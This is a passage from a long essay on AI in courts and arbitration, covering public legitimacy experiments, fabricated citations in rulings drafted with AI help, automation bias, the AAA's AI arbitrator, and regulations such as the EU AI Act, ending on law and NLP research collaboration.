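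Avery groups this with other arguments about what people are entitled to expect from a hearing. Someone contesting a fine expects a person to listen to her, explain how her arguments affected the result and take responsibility for it. Joshua Davis, whose work Avery discusses, argues that nobody should judge others under laws that do not also bind the judge. Judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so taking responsibility mostly means facing appeals, public criticism and, in serious cases, removal from office.

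A better model could answer the landlord's objections and revise its draft if he was right. But criticizing or removing the model would not hold it responsible as it would a judge, so someone else would have to answer for its rulings. A court could name that person in advance, but if she had to understand and defend each ruling, she would be doing much of a judge's work.

Avery tested whether authorship affects how people see the law. Participants all read the same ruling about the use of a public park. Some were told that the court had worked alone, some that AI had helped with the research, and others that AI had done the research and drafted the opinion, which the court merely approved. Participants gave the ruling significantly less moral authority when AI had done both tasks, and thought it less able to shape moral beliefs. Using AI only for research had a smaller negative effect. Similar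 experiments on legislation produced similar results.

These experiments show that good writing alone does not give an AI ruling the same public standing as a human judge's. They do not show that the public is right, or that its attitude will last. Avery acknowledges that there are few studies and that their samples are modest. A defender of AI judges could also say that a ruling is valid if an authorised body issues it, whatever people feel about its author. Avery replies that this addresses validity but not how law earns legitimacy among the people it governs. If the public became used to AI judgments, the practical problem might disappear, but the argument about responsibility would remain.

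Re describes a problem that better models could make worse. Persuasive legal writing carries weight partly because it takes skill and time. If anyone could instantly produce an excellent opinion for either side of almost any contested case, readers might stop treating an opinion's quality as a sign that the result was right. They would instead look at who had won, which judges had voted for the result and what trusted commentators thought of it. Volokh's competition would then select judges for a skill that no longer persuaded readers.

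Re also considers a more hopeful outcome, in which models give both sides the best available arguments and the stronger case becomes clear. A court could have a model write a dissent to every ruling. In the deposit dispute, the dissent would show the landlord his best grounds for appeal, and it might change the judge's mind if she read it before deciding.

Judges might instead give up AI writing tools, or return to ruling aloud straight after the hearing. Re compares such judges to chess grandmasters, whom people still admire although computers play better. Unlike a grandmaster's mistake, though, a mistake by a judge working without AI can harm someone else, for example by costing a tenant $900.

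## Errors in real courts and the limits of human checking

Most of the US federal judges who answered a recent survey had tried AI in their work, but very few had it write their rulings. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*) emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the bankruptcy, trial and appeal courts. They received 112 replies (22.3%), only six of them from appeal judges.

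News reports focused on the finding that more than 60% of these judges had used at least one of twelve AI tools. That figure includes the 19.6% who used one "rarely". Only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. When next asked what they used AI for, 51% said they did not use it in their work, including fifteen who had just said that they did. The most common tasks were legal research (30.0%) and reviewing documents (15.5%). Only two judges used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and two said they used it to make decisions.

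Judges who are keen on AI may have been more likely to reply, and those who use it quietly less likely. About 69 of the 502 judges reported using an AI tool. Depending on how many of the 390 who did not reply had ever used one, the share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 14% to 91%. The true figure is probably far from both extremes, but the survey does not establish that most federal judges use AI.

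The judges reported more research with AI by clerks and others in their chambers (39.8%) than by themselves, and some did not know whether their staff used AI at all. A fifth of the judges formally prohibited AI in chambers, and about a quarter had no official policy. By then, junior staff in Mississippi and New Jersey had used chatbots on rulings that their courts later published.

### A Mississippi order with invented plaintiffs

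In June 2025, teachers, students, parents and organisations challenged House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate blocked the law with a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. The order also claimed, without evidence, that three colleges or universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law. It attributed to the law four phrases that do not appear in it, including "critical race theory", and cited declarations from four people who, in the appeal court's words, "may not even exist".

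The state's lawyers pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that kept the same date, and removed the original from public view. When the state asked him to restore it, he refused and called the mistakes "clerical". Some people suspected AI because the made-up details sounded real, but one observer told News From The States that he could not prove it and doubted that anyone could.

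Wingate gave an explanation only after Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. In his reply, Wingate (2025) admitted that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information about the case, and that the court had mistakenly published an early draft that had not been through the usual review. He described the errors as a failure to confirm information and not as errors in the core legal reasoning.

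That description is too mild. A court that blocks a law before trial has to consider what harm the law is doing, and the claim about cancelled programmes was about that harm. The order also misquoted the law it was blocking.

The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a federal appeals case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025. Wingate did not explain the citation in his letter.

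He later granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues, and the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one judge asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision. On 22 October 2026 the court vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different trial judge, a power it rarely uses. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) quotes Judge Jerry Smith as calling the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph of the ruling, which ordered the result.

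| Ruling | Main problems | Evidence of AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Restraining order, 20 July 2025 | Invented parties, quotations and declarations | Wingate admits that a clerk used Perplexity |
| Corrected order, 23 July 2025 | A nonexistent case | No explanation; AI is a likely source |
| Preliminary injunction | Misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, according to the appeal court | None |

Smith wrote that the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. The remark was a jibe, not a finding that AI wrote the later rulings.

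The decision also hurt the plaintiffs Wingate had ruled for, who had no part in writing the faulty orders. Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues, although the appeals court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The plaintiffs might have lost the injunction anyway, since the court had other objections to it.

### New Jersey and Brazil

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss an investor lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers found serious errors in his opinion, and Grassley (2025) listed them in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed quotations to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted passages that do not appear in the decisions it cited, and misstated the outcomes of other cases.

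Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the court had published an early draft by mistake. His chambers already banned such use, but he had only told his staff orally. He has since put the ban in writing. According to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*, he filed a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the suit. The errors may therefore not have affected the result, although a judge who has already announced a result has some reason to reach it again.

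In 2023, Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises judges, demanded that the federal judge Jefferson Rodrigues explain a ruling that attributed invented precedents to one of the country's highest courts. The error apparently arose because someone had used ChatGPT to help write the ruling. Rodrigues blamed a staff member's mistake and a heavy workload.

In both American cases, lawyers for the losing side found the errors. They had a strong reason to check the ruling and knew how. A tenant without a lawyer might never think to ask whether the cases cited against her exist, and the landlord who won would have little reason to tell her. Courts have therefore probably made more of these errors than have come to light.

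Both judges said that the faulty drafts had skipped the normal review, so these drafts are poor evidence of how well that review works. The corrected Mississippi order is more worrying because it still cited the nonexistent case, even though the state had just shown Wingate's chambers that the first version contained made-up material.

### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, attributes the Mississippi and New Jersey errors to automation bias. Someone with this bias may accept a machine's wrong suggestion or overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. That could well describe the clerk and the intern, but it is unclear from the judges' letters whether anyone read the drafts carefully and believed them, or nobody read them carefully.

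One of the clearest experiments that can separate these possibilities comes from medicine. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

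A 2025 randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues is closer to a judge's work. Law students completed typical legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches a database of real sources. Students who used o1-preview handed in more invented material than those without AI, so they had not caught everything the model made up. Students who used Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as those without AI. The students were not judges, and both tools are now old, but the trial suggests that the choice of tool can matter more than a general warning to be careful.

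Legal work also has an advantage over reading mammograms, because a judge can look up a case and see whether it exists. Checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for takes much longer, because she has to read the case. If she reads the model's summary first, she may see in the case what the summary led her to expect.

A more accurate tool may not reduce the number of errors that reach the public if people check it less. Suppose a share *e* of drafts contain a serious error and the judge catches a share *c* of those. Then

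share of published rulings with a serious error = *e* × (1 − *c*)

If a tool makes errors in 20% of the rulings it drafts for a judge, and she catches 95% of them, 1% of her final rulings contain an error. If a better tool makes errors in only 2% of drafts, but she has come to trust it and catches only half, the result is still 1%. These figures are invented, and a judge who stays alert would benefit fully from the better tool, but staying alert is harder after fifty drafts without an error.

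### Fabricated citations in research tools

A chatbot answering only from its training can invent a plausible case name. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the AI's memo cited did not exist.

Companies that sell legal research tools reduce this risk by having the model search a database of real cases first and link its answer to them. Invented cases should then be rare, but the model can still misstate what a real case decided. Researchers at Stanford University found in 2024 that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were more reliable than general chatbots but still made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. *Judges increasingly using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Daniel Wu, 2026) reports that the companies say their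 tools have improved significantly since then. The Stanford figures describe older versions of the tools, and they count other mistakes as well as invented citations.

Judges do not use only the specialised tools. In the survey, 38.4% had used Westlaw's AI research and 28.6% had used ChatGPT.

An ordinary database search can catch a citation to a case that does not exist. Wingate now requires his staff to print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft, which should prevent another fake citation like *Cousins*. That rule alone would not have caught all the errors in New Jersey, because someone would have had to read the printouts to notice that the opinion misstated how some real cases had ended.

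### Who answers for an AI error

Lawyers who file fabricated citations can lose money and cases. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer who used AI to write much of a brief without verifying it. Eight months later, the same court took the Mississippi case away from Judge Wingate but did not sanction him.

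People who lose because of a judge's use of AI usually cannot sue the judge. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided in August 2026, a man sued a Nevada state judge in federal court, alleging that she had relied "wholly on artificial intelligence" to rule on his case. Judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones. The man argued that a ruling made without any human thought is not a judicial act. The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, disagreed and dismissed the suit because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the dispute concerned a case before the state judge. Navarro did not have to decide whether the allegation was true.

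The decision fits the purpose of immunity, which is to protect judges from being sued by everyone who loses. It also makes immunity depend on the kind of act the judge performed, however badly she performed it. Volokh points out in Reason that the losing party can still appeal, ask a higher court for a writ of mandamus (an order requiring the judge to do her duty), or raise the matter in disciplinary proceedings.

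An appeal works best when the AI has left a visible error, as it did in Mississippi. Even there, the state waited fifteen months from the first order to the appeal court's decision. If a judge let a model decide the deposit dispute and the ruling contained no mistake, an appeal court might see nothing to correct. Disciplinary proceedings would suit that case better because they can address how a judge reached a decision, as they did when Virginia's highest court removed the judge who tossed a coin. But someone would first have to find out how the judge had reached the decision. Outsiders could not prove that AI was used in Wingate's first order until he admitted it, even though the order was full of obvious inventions.

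### How careful judges use it

Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and one of the researchers behind the survey, told Daniel Wu that the AI tool he uses is "just an extra set of eyes". He says that before a hearing he gives it the parties' filings and asks for a timeline of the case, which would take his clerks 30 minutes to an hour. He may also ask for questions to put to the lawyers, or for weaknesses in the plaintiff's argument. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has AI draft the ruling, but only after he has decided.

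The judge first tested the AI on a case he had already finished, a seven-week trial about Texas election law. He and his clerks had taken ten months to review the evidence and write the opinion. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* confirms that he turned to the AI only after releasing his order. Within minutes, the AI produced an imperfect but usable first draft that included findings of fact. This was a sensible first test because he knew the evidence well enough to recognise mistakes, but he will know less about a new case when he first opens the file.

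In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit reversed a ruling by Rodriguez that had struck down part of Texas's election law. In a footnote in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, another judge, Jones (2026), criticised him for telling the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI in a case on that subject. She conceded that "whether it was this case is uncertain", but warned that the public must not come to think that judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools".

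Zeller, a company lawyer, replies in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* that the newspaper article described an experiment on a finished case, so it did not support the insinuation. He is right about the sequence of events. Jones's concern about public perception is still reasonable, since participants in Avery's experiments gave a ruling less moral authority when AI had helped to produce it. But Rodriguez drew criticism because he gave an interview, and a judge who used AI secretly would have avoided it. Her footnote may therefore discourage the openness that would let the public judge for itself.

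Deciding first protects the judge from simply adopting the model's result. An unnamed judge in Law360's *Judges On AI* similarly forms a preliminary view, then consults AI, then verifies the answer. But asking AI to write up a settled decision weakens the discipline that Re says writing imposes on a judge.

Some uses are also much harder to check than others. Rodriguez gave the example of an age discrimination case in which he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that seem discriminatory. He could easily look up each statement it identified, but to find out whether it had missed one, he would have to read the rest of the evidence, which is the work he was trying to avoid. The plaintiff's lawyer will usually point him to the most damaging statements, but a plaintiff without a lawyer may not know which ones matter.

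Many judges turn to AI because they lack staff. The R Street Institute reports that 68% of state courts had staff shortages in the past year, and Daniel Wu found that the time savings appeal especially to courts where judges have no team of clerks for research. Such a judge has no second clerk to independently review every draft, as Wingate now requires. She could still use AI for things she can check quickly herself, such as a timeline in which every entry links to its source document.

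## The case for automated decisions and the rules that restrict them

The first argument for automation is that many people wait years for a decision or never get one. India's courts have more than 56 million pending cases. If they closed a million more cases each year than they received, clearing the backlog would take more than 56 years. Other people never sue. If a lawyer would charge a tenant more than the $900 she hopes to recover from her landlord, she will usually let the landlord keep the money, even if her claim is strong.

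### What the defenders argue

Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, makes this argument on behalf of small businesses. She led the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private organisation that administers disputes outside the courts. According to techyes' *Ai judges arbitration*, she points out that most small and medium-sized businesses cannot afford legal help, and believes AI can make resolving disputes faster and more accessible. She also has a professional stake in the idea, which is a reason to check her figures but does not refute her argument. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reported in September 2026 that Clio, an AI company, had hired her to run its judiciary business.

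Defenders also point to how inconsistent judges are. In the car accident experiment, nearly a quarter of federal judges failed to apply a one-sentence rule that GPT-5 applied every time. Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto who co-founded a company selling legal predictions, expects software to remove most of this uncertainty. In 2016 he described a "legal singularity", a future in which people can find out the legal consequences of almost any situation before they act. Disputes about what the law means for agreed facts would then become rare. The landlord, for example, might have learned from software that he could not charge for the chair marks. But the parties to most lawsuits already agree about the law and dispute who did what. Alarie's software would not resolve factual questions, such as when the gouge by the door appeared.

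Adam Unikowsky bases his case for automated decisions on the quality of the models' work. In 2024, he compared Claude's answers with the Supreme Court's decisions and wrote that Claude could already serve as a justice. Lawfare reports that Justice Elena Kagan later praised Claude's "exceptional job" on a difficult question about a defendant's right to confront witnesses, though she added that she thinks she is better. Models have improved a great deal since then. But Claude was working from briefs by some of the country's best advocates, and the people with the greatest unmet need for a decision are the least likely to give a model the material it needs to decide well.

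Some defenders think that courts will adopt AI whatever its critics say. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, describes models that can read both sides' filings and draft a ruling, and calls their attraction for overburdened courts "likely irresistible". An opinion article in The National Law Review expresses the hope that the time saved will let judges concentrate on testimony and on what is fair in each case. That will depend on what governments do with the savings, since they could appoint fewer judges instead.

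The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig objects to the stigma attached to AI, and in December 2026 he discussed the rise of AI-written judicial opinions in *Against AI-Shaming v2* (Lessig, 2026). His general argument is that important people constantly have staff write for them and everyone accepts it, so anyone who shames ordinary people for using AI should also shame the powerful for using staff (quoted in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Lawrence Lessig*). This argument supports a judge who has no clerks better than one who has several. It also concerns who wrote an opinion, while the parties care more about who decided the case.

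Another law professor, Daniel Solove, says that "Claude is just a law clerk." *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk*, published in Reason, replies that scholarship and judicial opinions have different norms of authorship. An opinion is an exercise of government power, and one judge signs it only by convention. If that is right, a judge need not be ashamed of words she did not write, but she must still exercise the power herself.

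### Are small claims safe to automate?

A common proposal is to automate low-value disputes governed by clear rules first, but a dispute can easily have one of these properties without the other. The deposit dispute is worth only $900, but it involves contradictory witnesses and a vague standard. A million-dollar claim may depend on whether someone met a deadline. The $900 may also be a month's rent for the tenant, even if a court considers it a small sum.

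Small sums make errors less harmful but also harder to find. Suppose software decides a million $900 claims a year and gets 1% of them wrong. The 10,000 people who wrongly lose are out $9 million in total, but an appeal would probably cost each of them more than it could recover. A single $9 million mistake would almost certainly lead to an appeal. Human judges may well get more than 1% of such cases wrong, but a program that miscounts the 30 days will make the same mistake in every case.

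A court that automates claims for undisputed debts needs a way to find out which of the defendants who don't respond actually agree that they owe the money. These claims seem the safest to automate because the court has nothing to weigh, but a defendant may fail to respond because she never received the papers or did not understand them.

The other worry is that software will decide poorer people's cases while richer people still get a judge. Defenders can reply that many poorer people now get neither. This reply is strong where people would otherwise get no hearing, but weaker where a small claims court already gives each party fifteen minutes with a judge. Cheap software could also make the shortage of judges permanent, because a government that has the software is under less pressure to pay for more judges.

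A right of appeal would help. Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, suggests a pilot scheme in which both parties may agree to an AI judge and the loser may appeal to a human one. If the appeal costs money, poorer losers will be stuck with the machine's ruling. If it is free, many losers will use it, but the scheme could still save a lot. Suppose a ruling by software costs the court $10, a human hearing costs $500, and a share *a* of cases go to appeal. The average cost per case is

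10 + 500*a*

If 30% of cases go to appeal, the cost is $160, less than a third of the cost of hearing every case. These figures are invented, but they show that a court can afford free appeals as long as the software is much cheaper than a judge. The court would need enough judges to hear the appeals promptly, or the backlog would move to the appeal stage.

### How the AAA's AI arbitrator works

Arbitration is a private procedure in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute. The decision is called an award, and courts normally enforce it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes it as the first tool from a major arbitration institution to generate awards in actual disputes.

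It handles construction disputes between two parties who rely only on documents. Akin's *International Arbitration* adds that the cases must have a low value and no complex factual or legal issues, though the AAA plans to extend the service to other industries and larger claims. The system uses OpenAI's models, and the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* describe the procedure:

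1. The claimant files the case and pays $2,500. The other party has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and a case that the parties' contract commits to the AAA goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries.
3. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. A party can object to her, for example because of bias.
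4. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to review and edit. It then analyses them, and she can give it feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons, including any damages. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before she signs.

The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. Once they have the signed award, they can ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

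The AAA says on its web page that the AI does not make decisions on its own. Under its rules, however, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed and finalises. "Preliminary decision" is the more candid description, since the AI's draft names a winner and an amount.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) reports that its AI arbitrator service resolves cases 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% less. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the AAA posted in October 2025, before the launch, gave almost the same figures and attributed them to "early testing", so the current figures may be based mostly on tests rather than real cases. They also measure only speed and cost. To judge the quality of the drafts and of the review, outsiders would need to know how often the human arbitrator changed the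 winner or the amount, and whether experts agreed with the arbitrator's decisions.

The AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which runs on the same AI and models how an arbitrator might decide a case before anyone files it. It could discourage hopeless claims, but it could also let a company test its arguments on a system closely related to the one that will later draft the award. The AAA should measure whether this testing changes the results of real cases.

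The service does not yet reach the people the access-to-justice argument is meant to help, because its filing fee is more than the tenant's whole deposit. So far it tests whether AI can make arbitration cheaper for businesses that could already afford some form of it.

### What consent changes

An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, while a judge's power does not depend on it. If two neighbours can agree to settle their dispute by tossing a coin, two building firms can presumably agree to let a model draft the decision. The objection that a machine has no right to govern is therefore much weaker in arbitration. Practitioners interviewed by Mealey's (2026) treat consent as the basis of the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) scheme. Arbitration also raises much less concern about machines making law, because the AAA keeps its awards confidential and they do not bind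 later courts.

Consent covers only what the parties agreed to. The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerns a care centre that claimed about $1.2 million from a public health body. Their contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the centre gave notice nearly three years after the health body refused to pay. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late, relying on an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The court annulled his award in April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

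The court objected to how the arbitrator had reached his award. The parties had picked him from a list of ten and were entitled to a decision that was his own. Like Re, the court also noted that writing out the reasons can expose a wrong first impression. It did not find that the centre should have won. In such proceedings it cannot correct even an error of law, and Quebec's appeal court had already upheld a similar notice requirement.

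The Quebec Superior Court concluded from the invented sources that the arbitrator had probably delegated his authority to AI. The evidence shows only that he did not check the text. He might have decided to dismiss the claim himself and then asked a model to justify it. The court's reasoning largely covers this possibility too, because the court treated writing the reasons as part of the job the parties gave him. The court also thought that a party could reasonably believe he would have reconsidered if he had looked up the cases.

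The ruling does not forbid AI in arbitration. The court accepted research assistants, translation and help with citations, as long as the arbitrator keeps responsibility for the text. It also said minor uses might not justify annulling an award. The court quoted another Quebec judge's view that courts should welcome and regulate technology that improves access to justice instead of banning it.

Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI in an award without obvious fabrications. The AAA's rules make this harder because the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff to testify about the case. That protects arbitrators from losing parties, but it also hides how much of a draft the arbitrator changed. The AAA could solve this by keeping each draft and giving it to the parties with the signed award.

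Consent must also be informed and voluntary. The AAA asks the responding party to agree after the dispute has begun, when that party knows what is at stake and can still choose an ordinary arbitrator. By contrast, a tenant who needs somewhere to live will sign whatever a standard lease says about future disputes, and she may not learn what she agreed to until she asks for her deposit back.

### What the rules forbid, permit and require

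Courts cannot rely on consent in the same way, so they need rules. The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed set, regulates systems according to their intended purpose. It classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar tools in arbitration and other private procedures when the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The AAA's tool would therefore probably be high-risk if someone offered it in Europe.

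High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, document the systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the systems' limits, guard against automation bias and disregard the output. Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, and states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but do not bind anyone by themselves. The Act's binding list of prohibited practices does not include an AI judge.

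The Act, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, makes an exception to the high-risk category for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. According to the European Commission, a system that only transcribes hearings is outside the category, but one that also selects the key arguments may be inside it. The Commission considers a system that drafts decisions in small claims or orders for undisputed payments too close to the decision to use the exception, however small the sum.

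These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. The new date for this category is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, European judges must rely mainly on their own courts' policies and on existing law, such as the right to a fair hearing.

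The focus on intended purpose may also leave a gap. It suits a product that a company sells to courts better than a general chatbot that a judge or clerk uses. The invented material in the Mississippi and New Jersey rulings came from general tools of this kind.

Other authorities regulate what the judge does. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which the Quebec court quoted, do not let judges delegate decision-making authority to a computer program, however capable it is. China's Supreme People's Court took a similar position in 2022, allowing AI to advise judges but not to decide for them, and holding judges responsible for their decisions. In India, the High Court of Kerala told the state's lower courts in 2025 not to use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. It permits approved tools for other tasks and requires courts to keep a record of each use.

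A judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy, and put the answers in his ruling. In 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court found that he had not violated due process, because he had made his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. But it held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, and called for guidelines on the use of AI.

The United States has no single rule on AI for its courts. The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that advises them, has issued non-binding guidance that sorts uses of AI by risk. It advises courts to avoid altogether uses that affect matters such as incarceration, family relations and health, according to a table reproduced in R Street Institute's *Due Processing*. In January 2026 the California Senate passed SB 574, a bill against delegating decisions to AI.

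| Rules | Forbid | Permit | Require |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No explicit ban on an AI judge, though a recital reserves the final decision for people | Legal analysis and drafting, as high-risk uses | From December 2027, risk management, documentation and human oversight |
| Canadian Judicial Council | Delegating a decision to a program | Assistance | The judge's sole responsibility for the decision |
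| China's Supreme People's Court | AI deciding in a judge's place | Advice for reference | The judge's responsibility for the decision |
| High Court of Kerala | AI for findings, orders or judgments | Approved tools for other tasks | Human checking and a record of each use |
| AAA rules | A final award without a human arbitrator | An AI's preliminary decision and draft award | Consent from both parties and the arbitrator's signature |

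Kerala's rule is the strictest of these on its face, since it bars judges from using AI to reach individual findings as well as the result. It may also be the hardest to follow. A judge may ask an approved tool only for a list of relevant cases, but that list may determine what she finds. The Canadian and Chinese rules allow more help from AI and depend more heavily on what counts as delegation. None of these rules specifies how much of the case a judge must read herself before a decision counts as hers.

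### When the human reads only the draft

Suppose a court gives the deposit dispute to a model, and the judge receives a two-page draft in favour of the landlord. She reads only the draft, finds it sensible and signs it. Under most of these rules, a human has decided the case. But the tenant wrote her arguments for someone who would weigh them against the landlord's, and only the model has done that. The judge knows both sides' arguments only through the model's account of them. The Quebec Superior Court cites the old maxim "he who decides must hear" for this situation.

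The draft limits what the arbitrator can correct. She can check whether its argument makes sense and look up the cases it cites, but she cannot see that it left out a dated photograph of the gouge. The AAA's procedure partly deals with this, because the tenant could check the summary of her evidence and add the photograph. But the tenant would never see the draft award, so she could not object if it gave the photograph no weight. The AAA's rules do not require the arbitrator to form her own view before she sees the AI's draft, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this order matters.

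Courts could find out how well their judges review drafts. A low rate of changes would not be enough to go on, because it could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them carefully. To tell the difference, a court could slip some drafts with deliberate errors into a judge's pile and remove them before they became rulings. Suppose she corrects 5 errors in 500 real drafts and catches 6 of 20 planted ones. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, she catches roughly 30% of errors, so the real drafts contained about

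5 / 0.3 ≈ 17 errors

and about 12 of them became part of her rulings. With only 20 planted errors the estimate would be rough, but it would tell the court far more than a policy that a human must make the final decision.

Human review can be a real safeguard only if it uses some of the time that automation saves. The judge could read both sides' submissions and note a provisional result before opening the model's draft. This might take twenty minutes in a simple case, and she would still not have to write the decision from scratch. If the backlog is too large to allow even that, the court is in effect letting the model decide, and it should say so and offer a free appeal to someone who will read the file.

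The parties can do some of the checking too. Some California courts already publish a tentative ruling before the hearing, and the lawyers then argue about whether it is right. A court could do the same with an AI's draft, labelling it as AI-written and inviting objections before the judge decides. Lawyers for the losing side caught the errors in Mississippi and New Jersey, but only after the rulings had come out. A tentative draft would give lawyers a chance to catch such errors before the ruling. A tenant without a lawyer would benefit less, but she would at least learn which of her points the model had overlooked in time to tell the judge.

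## Joint work between computer scientists and legal scholars

Many of the experiments that could settle disputes about AI in courts need both legal and statistical knowledge. For example, a court that wanted to test its judges with planted errors would need a lawyer to write mistakes that a careful reader might miss, and a statistician to work out how many to plant. In 2023, Mahari and colleagues found few signs that legal scholars and NLP researchers work together.

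### How wide the divide is

The team read 171 papers that cite a 2020 overview of how NLP could benefit the legal system. They classed each paper as NLP, legal or interdisciplinary, based on where it appeared and where its authors worked. Only 10% were primarily interdisciplinary, and just one law review article cited the overview. The most common aim was predicting judgments, in 20% of the papers.

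In a survey of over 50 senior attorneys from 17 countries, many said NLP would help their firms with document review, drafting and legal research. Lawyers doing research need to know, for example, whether a later court has overturned a precedent, but work on recommending citations had largely ignored this question.

The method probably exaggerates the divide. The overview appeared at an NLP conference, so NLP researchers were the most likely to cite it, while a law professor writing on the same subject might cite legal scholarship instead. The overview also discusses judgment prediction at length, which would attract citations from papers on prediction. Mahari and colleagues expect their findings to hold for the whole field, but they acknowledge this is an intuition.

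A newer and larger count covers topics but not collaboration. For the master's thesis *Trend Analysis of NLP Utilization in the Legal Domain*, Sergoyan (2025) trained a language model to sort 3,578 papers, and the model identified 988 as legal NLP. About 54% dealt with legal research and managing legal information. In interviews, he also asked 12 attorneys and company lawyers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to rank seven uses of AI. Drafting came first, with an average rank of 1.42. Legal decision-making came last, with 5.17, but these lawyers have less use than a judge for a tool that decides cases. The other five uses averaged between 3.67 and 4.67, and those differences are too small to mean much with 12 people.

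Lan and Zhang's *Exploring the Intersection of AI, Language, and Law* analysed 610 publications from 2001 to 2024 and still found the field fragmented. The divide therefore seems real, but nobody has replicated the 10% figure on a broader sample.

### Choosing a task and finding the cases

LegalBench is the best-known attempt to let lawyers choose what language models are tested on. Guha, Ho and colleagues (2022) published a prototype with 44 tasks and invited computer scientists and lawyers to add more. They asked legal professionals for tasks that measure an interesting kind of reasoning or would be useful in practice, checked the submissions for legal correctness, and made the contributors co-authors. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) then released 162 tasks from 36 sources.

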